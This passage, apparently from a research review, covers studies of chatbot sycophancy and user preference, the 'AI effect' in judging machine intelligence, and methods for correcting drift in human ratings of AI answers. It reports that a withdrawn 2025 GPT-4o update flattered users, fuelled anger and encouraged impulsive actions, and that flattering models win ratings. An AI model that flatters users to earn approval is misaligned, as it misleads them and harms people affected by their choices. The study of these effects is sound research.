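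The sycophantic group was also more inclined than the neutral group to ask its chatbot for personal advice. Its preference for close friends and family over the chatbot was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale. The difference appeared early and persisted, which looks more like a quick change of opinion than a craving that grows with use.

*LLMs as Oracles* (2026) describes a three-week study in which people increasingly used a sycophantic model to answer subjective personal questions (a correlation with time of 0.62). With a balanced model, the rise was not statistically significant (a correlation of 0.40). But a direct comparison found no difference between the two trends (p = 0.99), so the sycophancy may have had nothing to do with the increase.

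### Flattery at first contact

In Ibrahim and colleagues' last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, without labels, and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Nobody in this experiment had used the versions for weeks, so the result shows that many people like flattery immediately but doesn't show that they learned to like it.

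*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar preference. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel with a model that treated their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those told they were justified rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the model 8–9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends.

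The comparison exaggerates the appeal of flattery because the other model told people they were wrong, so some of the difference could come from people disliking criticism. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral version avoids this problem.

In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from agreement. They gave people the same verdict on an imagined quarrel in either a friendly or a machine-like tone. Tone did not significantly affect quality ratings or people's willingness to return, whereas agreement raised both.

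There may also be a limit to how much agreement people reward. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. On five-point scales, the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 0.78 points lower for respect and 0.64 lower for satisfaction than the ordinary model. The two versions instructed to be sycophantic scored no better than the ordinary model, which already sided with users' stated views 72–80% of the time on three tests where a neutral model would score 50%. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest benefit from extra flattery. It also can't show whether people disliked the accuracy-first version's disagreement or the way it expressed it.

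### Why did the two long experiments differ?

| | Kirk and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main difference between versions | Warmth | Agreement |
| Model | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
| Conversations | 20 in four weeks | 12 in three weeks |
| Topics | Personal life or UK policy | Personal decisions |
| Pleasure | Warm versions became less engaging | Mood flat or slightly lower |
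| Feeling understood | Fell | Rose |

The results differ partly because the studies measured different reactions. A warm model became less engaging, and a sycophantic one made people feel more understood. The studies roughly agree on pleasure, which did not grow with either kind of model.

However, Kirk and colleagues also asked whether people felt understood, and scores fell by 1.7 points a week on a 100-point scale, faster with the warmer versions. The measure combined feeling understood with feeling connected to the AI and believing that it was aware of one's thoughts. The score could therefore fall because a person became more doubtful that the model was aware of anything, even if they felt that it followed their reasoning better each week.

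Another plausible explanation is that warmth and agreement affect people differently. Jokes and invented life stories may lose their appeal with repetition, whereas agreement applies to whatever problem the user brings that day. But the warm versions of Llama were also more agreeable. On tests of sycophancy, the model's average score rose from 37% to 89% as the researchers adjusted the vector from strongly cold to strongly warm, a range slightly wider than the one participants used. If agreement alone made people feel more understood over time, the warm versions should have shown some of that benefit.

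The topic of conversation doesn't explain the contrast well either, because personal conversations also lost their appeal in Kirk and colleagues' study. Topic does seem to affect how much people want more, though. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned conversation topics and asked participants, before and after, whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues.

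| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Daily use of ChatGPT was therefore not enough to make people want it as a confidant. The shift was larger among people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings, but people who share more feelings also give it more to validate. They may also have wanted to confide in it more because it turned out to be better at this than they expected, without any change in taste. In two shorter experiments by Shi and colleagues, people rated an AI's emotional support higher after five minutes of conversation than they had expected to, including those who would have preferred a human listener.

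Neither long experiment directly measured whether users' standards changed, because participants rated new answers in every session. If a model makes similar jokes each day, its conversation may be duller on the twentieth day than on the first, and a user could rate it lower without having changed standards. Having participants rate the same responses at the start and end would have distinguished a change in standards from a change in the conversations. Separating the effects of warmth and agreement would also have required varying each independently, with the same topics and questions for everyone.

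### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI said the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it had added as a reward signal can favour agreeable answers. It believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no test of the thumbs data alone.

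Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

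OpenAI's account provides little evidence about whether anyone's standard changed. The people who complained may not have been the ones who liked the test version, so the episode may not be a fast version of habituation, in which people enjoyed the flattery and then tired of it within days. The account is better evidence that a model can get good ratings from users while behaving in ways its own developer considers harmful.

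### What first impressions miss

In a one-session test, the warm versions of Llama would have scored 11 points higher than the cold ones for engagement, but their average lead over the month was 7.4 points. Suppose a developer made a different improvement to the cold version that raised all its ratings by 6 points. The warm version would still lead by 5 points in the first session, but it would trail by 2 in the twentieth. A developer who tested only the first session would therefore choose the version that people later find less engaging.

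Repeated praise can also lose its value, even if each answer seems good by itself. If an assistant calls a user's business idea brilliant, the user may be pleased and press thumbs-up. After it has said the same about four more ideas, the user knows the praise carries no information, but the earlier thumbs-up ratings remain in the data.

People notice some faults in an answer only after they act on it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to rate their conversations with AI models, then rate them again an average of 44 hours later. Trust ratings fell for 32 of the 71 conversations and rose for 8. Relying on ChatGPT, one participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that it had been repealed.

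Eight people are too few to show how common such revisions are. Participants had also learned more about the answers before they lowered their ratings, so the lower ratings aren't evidence that their standards had risen. In the terms of the tenant example, the perceived correctness fell and the threshold may have stayed the same. A researcher who asks people to re-rate saved answers needs to know whether those people have checked the answers since first rating them.

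Other harms fall on people who don't give the rating. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, users were pleased with flattering advice, but it made them less likely to apologise to the people they had quarrelled with.

Developers could track how often people come back instead of asking what they think of each answer, but return visits measure wanting more than liking. If people enjoy a warm model less over time but grow more reluctant to give it up, its usage could stay high or even rise. A company that trained only for return visits could reward the pattern that Kirk and colleagues regard as a warning sign.

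## Why do people keep changing what counts as impressive AI?

People have often treated a task as a sign of intelligence until a machine could do it, and then decided that it was not, a pattern called the AI effect. It resembles the way chatbot users' standards rise, but it concerns whether a system deserves to be called intelligent rather than whether its answer is good enough. Experiments suggest that news of AI advances changes which traits people consider essential to being human. It is less clear whether people are defending humans' special status or have learned something about the tasks.

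### Where the idea comes from

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, whom Douglas Hofstadter quoted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) under the name Tesler's Theorem: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Tesler writes in *CV* that he actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's wording describes a field that never gets credit for its successes, while Tesler's is about the meaning of intelligence. Tesler explains that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do isn't intelligence. He wrote this decades later and may have remembered the remark as neater than it was.

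Another popular quotation describes a "chorus of critics" who respond to each new achievement, such as a program that plays good checkers, by saying "That's not thinking". Writers usually credit it to the 2004 edition of McCorduck's (1979) history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, although the blog Daring Fireball (2016) reproduces it without her name. McCorduck disagrees with these critics, since she considers what AI does a form of thinking.

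In 2002, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested that understanding how AI works can make it seem ordinary. "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical," he said, as quoted in the British magazine Prospect. The magazine gives the example of handwriting recognition, which people decided had never been AI once it became a useful product. Tesler's explanation depends on human pride, but Brooks's would apply even if nobody felt threatened.

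### Chess

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would capture what is central to human thought. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored and ask to talk about poetry instead.

IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It searched about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter said, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He complained that the program revealed nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard.

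Hofstadter openly admitted that he had been wrong about chess, though his change of view looks like a clear case of moving the goalposts. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't.

### Conversation

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to avoid arguing about the word "think". In a passage reproduced in RPI's *The Turing Test*, he wrote that if common usage decided whether machines can think, an opinion poll could answer the question, and he called that absurd. He suggested a game instead, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

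For decades the Turing test seemed very hard to pass. In Physics World's *The Turing Test 2.0*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque recalls that in the late 1970s he and his colleagues thought a machine that passed would mean their work was done, and other people's too. Critics of AI also took the test seriously while machines were failing it. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* criticized programmers for being unable to build a machine that passed.

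In 2025 Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen reported that two models had passed the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes the experiments, which had nearly 500 participants. Each judge chatted with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, or 15 in a replication, and then guessed which was human. The table shows how often judges picked the AI. A "persona" in the table is an instruction to play a particular human character.

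| System | With a persona | Without a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | – | 23% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the real people did. In April 2025, Stuff's *ChatGPT just passed the Turing test* (2025) questioned how well the Turing test measures intelligence, and a commenter on a forum post about the paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, wanted a stricter version before anyone called it passed. Bergen himself now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

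The results support Bergen's view that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, rather than by showing how much they knew. The same model scored twice as high when it had a character to play, and a simple script from the 1960s did about as well as GPT-4o, neither of which should happen in a good test of intelligence.

### Experiments on human uniqueness

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in the AI effect when the program AlphaGo was beating the best players of the board game Go. They noticed that conversations about such victories tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*). They then ran five studies with a total of 5,111 people (Santoro and Monin, 2023, *The AI Effect*).

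First, about 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were on 20 attributes. The ratings confirmed that ten of these, such as using logic and language, were "shared" with AI, while the other ten, such as humour, morality and love, were "distinctive" to humans. In the main experiment, about 800 people read an article on either AI advances or trees and then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. Further studies tested other explanations, including participants just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last study, a brief mention of AI advances was enough to produce the effect.

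A statistically significant effect can still be small. With about 400 people in each group, the main experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small.

Participants did not rate the shared attributes, such as logic and language, lower after reading that machines were good at them, although the researchers had expected them to. This weakens the study as evidence for Tesler's remark. Participants also rated how essential each attribute was to being human, not how much intelligence it required. Someone can think that logic takes intelligence and still consider love more essential to being human.

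Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, found a fall in the importance people gave to agency, meaning abilities such as planning, communication and thought. They ran three experiments with 920 people in China. In the first two, participants read that robots had either a lot of agency or very little. In the third, everyone read about progress in robotics, and then read a claim that robots' agency either was or was not similar to humans'.

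| Experiment | Rating after reading that robots have high or humanlike agency | Rating after reading that they do not | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (240 people) | 4.65 | 5.20 | 0.59 |
| 2 (350 people) | 4.85 | 5.27 | 0.48 |
| 3 (330 people) | 4.63 | 4.84 | 0.23 |

These results are hard to interpret because the rating scale ran from 1, "more essential for robots", to 7, "more essential for humans". A person who has just read that robots are good at planning might decide that planning is essential for robots and move their rating towards the middle, without thinking planning any less important for people.

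Xu and colleagues attribute the fall to a threat to human distinctiveness, which they measured in the second experiment with statements including one about robots blurring the boundary between humans and machines. This measure accounted for only about a fifth of the effect (0.08 of 0.42 points). Xu and colleagues also suggest that earlier studies found no fall because they used abilities people had long associated with machines, such as computation. That explanation is incomplete, since Santoro and Monin's shared attributes also included language and communication.

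In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) asked people about agency and experience (the ability to feel) before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, people considered agency and experience less uniquely human, but rated themselves higher on both.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Santoro and Monin's experiments, which took place before ChatGPT made language models widely known. Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these models routinely still feel threatened by AI advances.

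### Protecting humans or learning about tasks?

One interpretation of the AI effect is that people change the test so that humans still seem special. MIT Technology Review suggests that the Turing test is famous partly because we feel safe as long as machines can't imitate us. Santoro and Monin's results fit this view, since people who read an article about AI advances rated love as more essential to being human, even though the article gave them no obvious reason to.

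But people could give these answers without feeling threatened. If asked what is essential to being a whale, someone who had just read about fish might mention breathing air, while someone who had just read about elephants might mention living in the sea. Similarly, people who have just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "different from AI", while those who read the article about trees would make a different comparison.

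The other interpretation is that people learn a task never required what they thought it did. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, takes this view and suggests we should marvel at how much machines achieve "without any genuine intelligence".

Probability theory shows why such a change of mind can be reasonable. Suppose we think a new program has a 10% chance of being intelligent in some general sense. We believe that an intelligent program would pass a certain test 80% of the time and an unintelligent one only 1% of the time. If the program passes, its chance of being intelligent is

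(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 90%

We then discover that unintelligent programs can pass half the time by fast searching or imitation. Raising their chance of passing from 0.01 to 0.50 lowers the probability that the program is intelligent to about 15%. The program's performance is the same, but it is now much weaker evidence of intelligence. People learned something like this about chess from Deep Blue. They might have expected a great human chess player to be good at other intellectual tasks, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

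People can also revise their theory of intelligence without denying that a machine is intelligent. *Douglas Hofstadter, LLMs and self-referentiality* (Clark, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who got the idea from Hofstadter's book that self-reference had a lot to do with the secret of intelligence. Aaronson now observes that language models became able to talk about themselves as a by-product.

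Hofstadter has changed his mind too. In an interview posted as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI*, he says AI may become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, and that he hates the idea. He would have been unlikely to reach that conclusion if he had cared only about protecting human pride.

The timing of an objection can help separate the two interpretations. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that someone could answer questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2023) pointed out that a judge could catch a machine with irrelevant questions about human bodies and senses. Both objections were made before GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, so neither was invented to dismiss that result, though people can also defend human uniqueness in advance.

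An experiment could test the motives more directly. Researchers would ask people how much intelligence a task requires, tell them that a person or a machine had done it and how, and then ask again.

| What people learn | If they are protecting human distinctiveness | If they are learning about the task |
|---|---|---|
| A machine did it by reasoning much as people do | Rating falls | Rating stays the same |
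| A machine did it by brute-force search | Rating falls | Rating falls |
| A person did it by memorizing the answers | Rating stays the same | Rating falls |

If both motives operate at once, the ratings would fall in every row, perhaps by different amounts. The closest experiment, *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, showed people short videos presenting language models in one of these ways. The companion videos led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models. How a system is described can therefore change how much credit people give it, but the researchers did not ask how much intelligence particular tasks require.

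### Do enthusiasts lower the test?

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that enthusiasts declare success too early. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test. Axios' *AI looks beyond the Turing test* (2018) points out that the chatbot's supposed age and limited English gave judges a reason to excuse its failings.

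The promoters had set the pass mark at 30%. They took it from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 the average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Jones and Bergen instead compared the models with real people, which makes 50% the natural mark. By the 2014 standard, GPT-4.5 would have passed even without a persona, at 36%. By the 2025 standard, Goostman's 33% would be a clear failure. (The two events also used different judges and rules.)

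Some enthusiasts, such as Herbert Simon, credit computers with thinking without relying on a test. Simon, quoted in *Will AI Succeed?*, wrote in 1995 that computers had already been thinking for 35 years, sometimes even creatively. If nobody fixes the criterion beforehand, either side can avoid admitting a mistake. But a fixed criterion can also prove to be bad, as the 30% pass mark did. The AI researcher Mark Riedl therefore thinks it is futile to set any definite boundary for intelligence and prefers a test that produces a score.

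### An intelligent system or a good answer?

The AI effect and harsher product ratings can occur separately. Someone may trust a calculator completely without calling it intelligent, or call a chatbot brilliant and still press thumbs-down because its answer is too long. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a blog post that treats the definition of intelligence as a matter of word usage, describes an entrepreneur who was impressed by the latest language models but insisted they were clearly not intelligent.

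Surveys also show that people attribute little mind to products they use. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people rated ChatGPT about as capable as a rock of feeling pleasure and pain, and rated AI systems in general between inanimate objects and ants for abilities such as planning. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users, who evidently found it useful.

Arena voters became more likely to reject answers from unchanged models, but they were judging whether the answers were acceptable and may not have changed their idea of intelligence. A rising adaptation level could contribute both to these rejections and to changing ideas of intelligence, by making last year's answers seem mediocre and last year's achievements seem ordinary. The second interpretation of the AI effect, however, has no close parallel in product ratings. For example, a tenant who learns that a model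 writes by predicting the next word has no new reason to reject its correct explanation of a lease.

*Defending humankind* (2023) comes closest to linking the two. In its four experiments with 1,708 people, participants liked the same artwork less when they believed AI had made it. The difference was larger among those who thought only humans can be creative, so beliefs about human uniqueness can affect ratings of a product. The result may not apply to chatbots, whose users already know that every answer comes from AI. The study also did not test whether AI advances had strengthened beliefs in human uniqueness.

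*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes belief in a model's intelligence from belief that it has feelings, and relates such beliefs to trust. Trust is not the same as a user's threshold for accepting an answer, since a user can distrust a model but accept its answer after checking it.

No study seems to have measured both the AI effect and ratings of chatbot answers in the same people. Researchers could add a step to Santoro and Monin's experiment and have everyone rate the same saved answers after reading about AI or trees. If the people who read about AI rejected more answers, the reading would have either raised their threshold for a good answer or made them look more closely for faults. They might instead prefer different answers without being stricter, because they give more weight to humour and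 personality, the traits that Santoro and Monin's readers came to value more.

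## How can a change in rating standards be measured and corrected?

The most direct way to find out whether raters have changed is to have them rate the same answers again. Because the questions and answers are the same, any change in the ratings must come from the raters or the conditions in which they rate. A company can then subtract that change from the ratings of its newer models. Exam boards have long checked their markers this way. The method is harder to use than it sounds because people often disagree with their own earlier ratings, and a rating also depends on the other answers in the test.

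### The anchor method step by step

The method uses anchor responses, or anchors for short, and has four steps.

1. Save a few hundred questions together with answers that range from poor to excellent.
2. Mix these anchors into the current rating work, in random order and unmarked, so that raters treat them like any other answer.
3. For each period, calculate how far the anchors' ratings have moved since the first period.
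4. Subtract that movement from the change in the ratings of the models under test.

Suppose raters accept 80% of a model's answers in January and 78% of its successor's answers in June. The successor seems slightly worse. Over the same months, however, acceptance of the anchors falls from 70% to 62%. The corrected change is

(78 − 80) − (62 − 70) = +6 points

The new model therefore gained about 6 points, and its raw score fell only because the raters had become harsher.

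Subtracting percentage points is a rough correction, because the same rise in the threshold affects strong and weak answers differently, as it did on Arena. On the same normal curve, the fall in the anchors' acceptance rate corresponds to a rise of 0.22 standard deviations in the acceptance threshold. That rise would have lowered the January model's acceptance rate from 80% to about 73%, so the successor's 78% is a gain of about 5 points. The table shows how the same rise would affect other answers.

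| Accepted in January | Accepted in June |
|---|---|
| 98% | 97% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 7% |

A change in the raters' threshold hardly affects the acceptance rate of answers that nearly everyone accepts or rejects, so most anchors should come from the middle of the range. A few excellent answers are still useful as a check. If their acceptance rate dropped by ten points, a higher threshold could not fully explain the drop, and the raters' taste might have changed.

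In a study by Zhang and colleagues, each of 63 scientists rated one research idea twice, and this repeated idea served as the anchor. Between the two rounds, the researchers adjusted an AI system to match the first ratings and had it select the AI-generated ideas for the second. The AI-generated ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher than those in the first, on a scale from 0 to 10, but the repeated idea rose by 0.44, so the corrected change was −0.16 (95% range −0.77 to 0.45). The researchers concluded that the apparent gain disappears once drift is taken into account. But because each scientist rated only one anchor, the range is wide enough to include a real gain larger than 0.29.

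### How many ratings does it take?

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company needs this many independent ratings in each period:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

The first bracket depends on the significance level and the chance of detection, and the second depends on how much individual verdicts vary. The formula divides by the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many ratings.

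Among the fourteen Arena pairs with votes in both 2023 and 2024, the threshold rose by about 0.05 standard deviations a month. At that pace, acceptance of the anchors would drop from 70% to about 68% in a month. Detecting that drop would take roughly 10,000 ratings in each month, but if the two months were five months apart, about 400 ratings in each would be enough. Checking twice a year with a large sample is therefore more informative than checking every month with a small one.

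Ratings from the same person, or from people who work under the same conditions, aren't independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the problem with a standard formula from survey research. If raters come in groups of *m* and ratings within a group have a correlation of ρ, dividing the number of ratings by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ gives the equivalent number of independent ratings. In their example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide as much information as 48 independent raters. The formula also applies when 137 people each rate ten anchors. With a correlation of 0.1, their 1,370 ratings are equivalent to about 720 independent ones, and the company would need about 2,600 ratings to get the information of 1,370 independent ones.

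The corrected score is also less certain than the raw one, because it combines the errors of both measurements. In the example above, with 1,370 independent ratings of the models and 1,370 of the anchors in each month, the 6-point gain would have a 95% range of about 1 to 11 points.

### Frozen models as anchors on Arena

Arena's visitors write their own questions, so the site can't insert saved answers into ordinary battles. It can instead use its frozen models as a looser anchor, since they stay the same even though the questions change.

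Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they estimated the monthly change in the share of "both are bad" votes, using all the frozen pairs that did not include that model. They then subtracted those changes from the votes on the model's own pairs. The correction cut the average trend from +1.40 to +0.19 points a month. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a significant fall.

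The correction removed about 86% of the trend using only votes on other pairs, so most of the trend must have been common to all the models. The correction removes anything that affects all the models alike, including harder questions or an influx of strict voters. This helps compare models fairly across months, but it doesn't explain why the votes changed. Chen and colleagues describe saved prompts and answers as a stricter anchor because these also hold the task fixed.

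A company could do something similar inside a product by letting an old frozen model answer a small random share of users' questions. Changes in that model's thumbs-down rate would show how much of a change in ratings had nothing to do with the new model. But some users would get worse answers.

Chen and colleagues also warn against removing all drift. If people now use an assistant for work that matters more to them, their higher standard is real and the company should know about it. The researchers recommend reporting both a corrected score and a current one. In the earlier example, the 78% shows how satisfied people are in June, and the 6-point gain shows that the model improved.

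### Rater severity in exam marking

Exam boards face the same problem when thousands of people mark essays over several weeks. One common check is to mix in scripts that senior examiners have already marked and see whether each marker gives them the agreed mark. To compare years, boards can also have this year's markers rescore some of last year's scripts.

The standard statistical tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre introduced in 1989. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on tests of how well people work with AI, gives its formula, here without the subscripts for the individual person, task and rater:

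log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ

Pₖ is the chance that a rater gives mark *k*, and Pₖ₋₁ is the chance of the mark just below it. θ is the student's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching mark *k* from the mark below. If the only marks are pass and fail, there is just one τ. When θ − δ − τ equals 1, a rater of average severity (λ = 0) passes an essay 73% of the time, and a stricter rater (λ = 0.5) passes it 62% of the time.

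For AI answers, θ would be the quality of the AI model and δ the difficulty of the question. A researcher can measure drift by letting each rater's severity, λ, take a different value in each period. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions of the many-facet Rasch model assume that severity doesn't depend on the order in which a rater does the work, which rules out drift.

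Differences in reviewers' severity can hide improvement in an AI system. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter colleague joined and took over about half of the recordings. On the same batches, the new reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower. This change alone would have lowered the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the raw scores did stop rising. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. Support desk complaints were consistent with this improvement, as complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to those about technical issues.

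Because the two reviewers scored the same batches, the researchers could tell that one was stricter, but they had to assume that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. If both had become stricter by the same amount, the adjusted scores would have made the agent look worse. The Rasch formula has the same limitation. It contains only the difference between θ and λ, so raising both by 0.5 leaves every predicted mark the same. Anchors solve this by fixing θ for some items.

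### Old voices in new listening tests

Speech researchers have unusually good material for testing whether ratings hold up over time, because the organizers of yearly contests published both recordings and scores. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) played English recordings from 2008 to 2020 to 304 new listeners, each of whom heard one recording from each of 187 sources. They describe the test in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* and later reused its recordings.

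The order of the sources within each contest stayed largely the same, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 between the old and new average scores. The scores themselves were much less stable, typically differing by 0.09 to 0.77 points on a five-point scale, depending on the contest. These differences don't measure drift over time, because the new listeners were native speakers of Japanese and heard a different mixture of recordings.

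Cooper and Yamagishi found in their later experiments that the mixture of recordings in a test can by itself lower a score by more than a point. They cite another experiment in which scores changed depending on whether the other recordings were mostly good or mostly bad, even though the test included fixed anchor recordings. They also note that Tacotron 2, a well-known synthesizer from Google, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in 2022. The listeners, sentences and versions of the system differed, so nobody can say how much of the drop came from better competition. The problem has since become a research topic, and the 2024 VoiceMOS Challenge, a contest for programs that predict listeners' scores, devoted one track to tests made up of high-quality systems.

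Anchors can therefore lose points simply because the new AI answers around them are better. A company that only wants to correct its scores can accept this, since the surrounding answers also affect the new model's scores. A researcher who wants to know whether people's standards have changed outside the test needs a different design, such as randomly assigning some raters to judge the anchors among today's answers and others to judge them in an exact copy of the original session. A fall in the anchors' scores in the copied session would be evidence of lasting drift, and any further fall among today's answers would come from the surrounding answers.

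### How often do people disagree with themselves?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 cases in PRISM, a public dataset of people's scores for AI answers, where the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 cases (20%). In 44 of these, the question, answer and model were exactly the same. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

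The 44 cases can't be used to calculate an error rate because they leave out identical exchanges that received similar scores. Context may also explain some of the differences, since PRISM's participants often rated several answers side by side and a greeting could have scored differently depending on the answers shown with it. Still, many people probably have no firm opinion about how good a greeting is, but the form requires a number.

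Choices between two answers are noisy too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent if they had first called one answer "much better" (74%) than if they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

People seem to rate more consistently when the question depends less on taste. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two answers were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. No second rating differed from the first by more than one point.

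The largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. It analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs of patients, twice each, with the details reordered so that people would not recognize them. People changed their answers 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when both patients had several points in their favour.

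### Telling drift from noise

Averaging many ratings reduces noise but not drift. In Zhang and colleagues' study, one scientist's rating of the repeated idea would have had to change by 4.4 points out of 10 for the researchers to be confident that the change was real. For the average of all 63 scientists, a change of about 0.6 points would have been enough.

An average can miss a change of taste, however, because half of the raters might move one way and half the other. Repeating some items within a session, as Keswani and colleagues did, helps to find such changes. People's tastes have little time to change within an hour, so disagreement within a session is mostly noise. Suppose a person chooses answer A with probability *p* in January and *q* in June, and each choice is independent. Then

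Disagreement between months − average disagreement within a month = (*p* − *q*)²

If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.7, two choices made in January disagree 18% of the time and two made in June disagree 42% of the time, for an average of 30%. A January choice and a June choice disagree 34% of the time. The person's probability of choosing A has fallen by 20 percentage points, but this adds only 4 percentage points to the disagreement. A researcher who had only one choice from each month might mistake the whole 34% for a change of mind.

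Keswani and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each patient feature, separately for each session. Estimates from sessions further apart predicted slightly less similar choices (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that some of the changes were more than noise. But each estimate rests on only 60 choices, so noisy answers alone can make a person's priorities seem to change. Some people appeared to rely on fewer features in later sessions, either because they had settled on what mattered or because they were tired.

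A change in the amount of noise can also look like drift. In another dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. If a company hired more people like them, its average harm rating would fall even though nobody's standard had changed.

Frequent checking creates false alarms. Many companies now use AI models as judges, and a judge can change when its developer updates it. To detect such changes, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had the current judge repeatedly score anchors, a fixed set of items that people had already rated. A change in the product can't affect these items, so a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. But when Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated runs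 in which nothing had changed.

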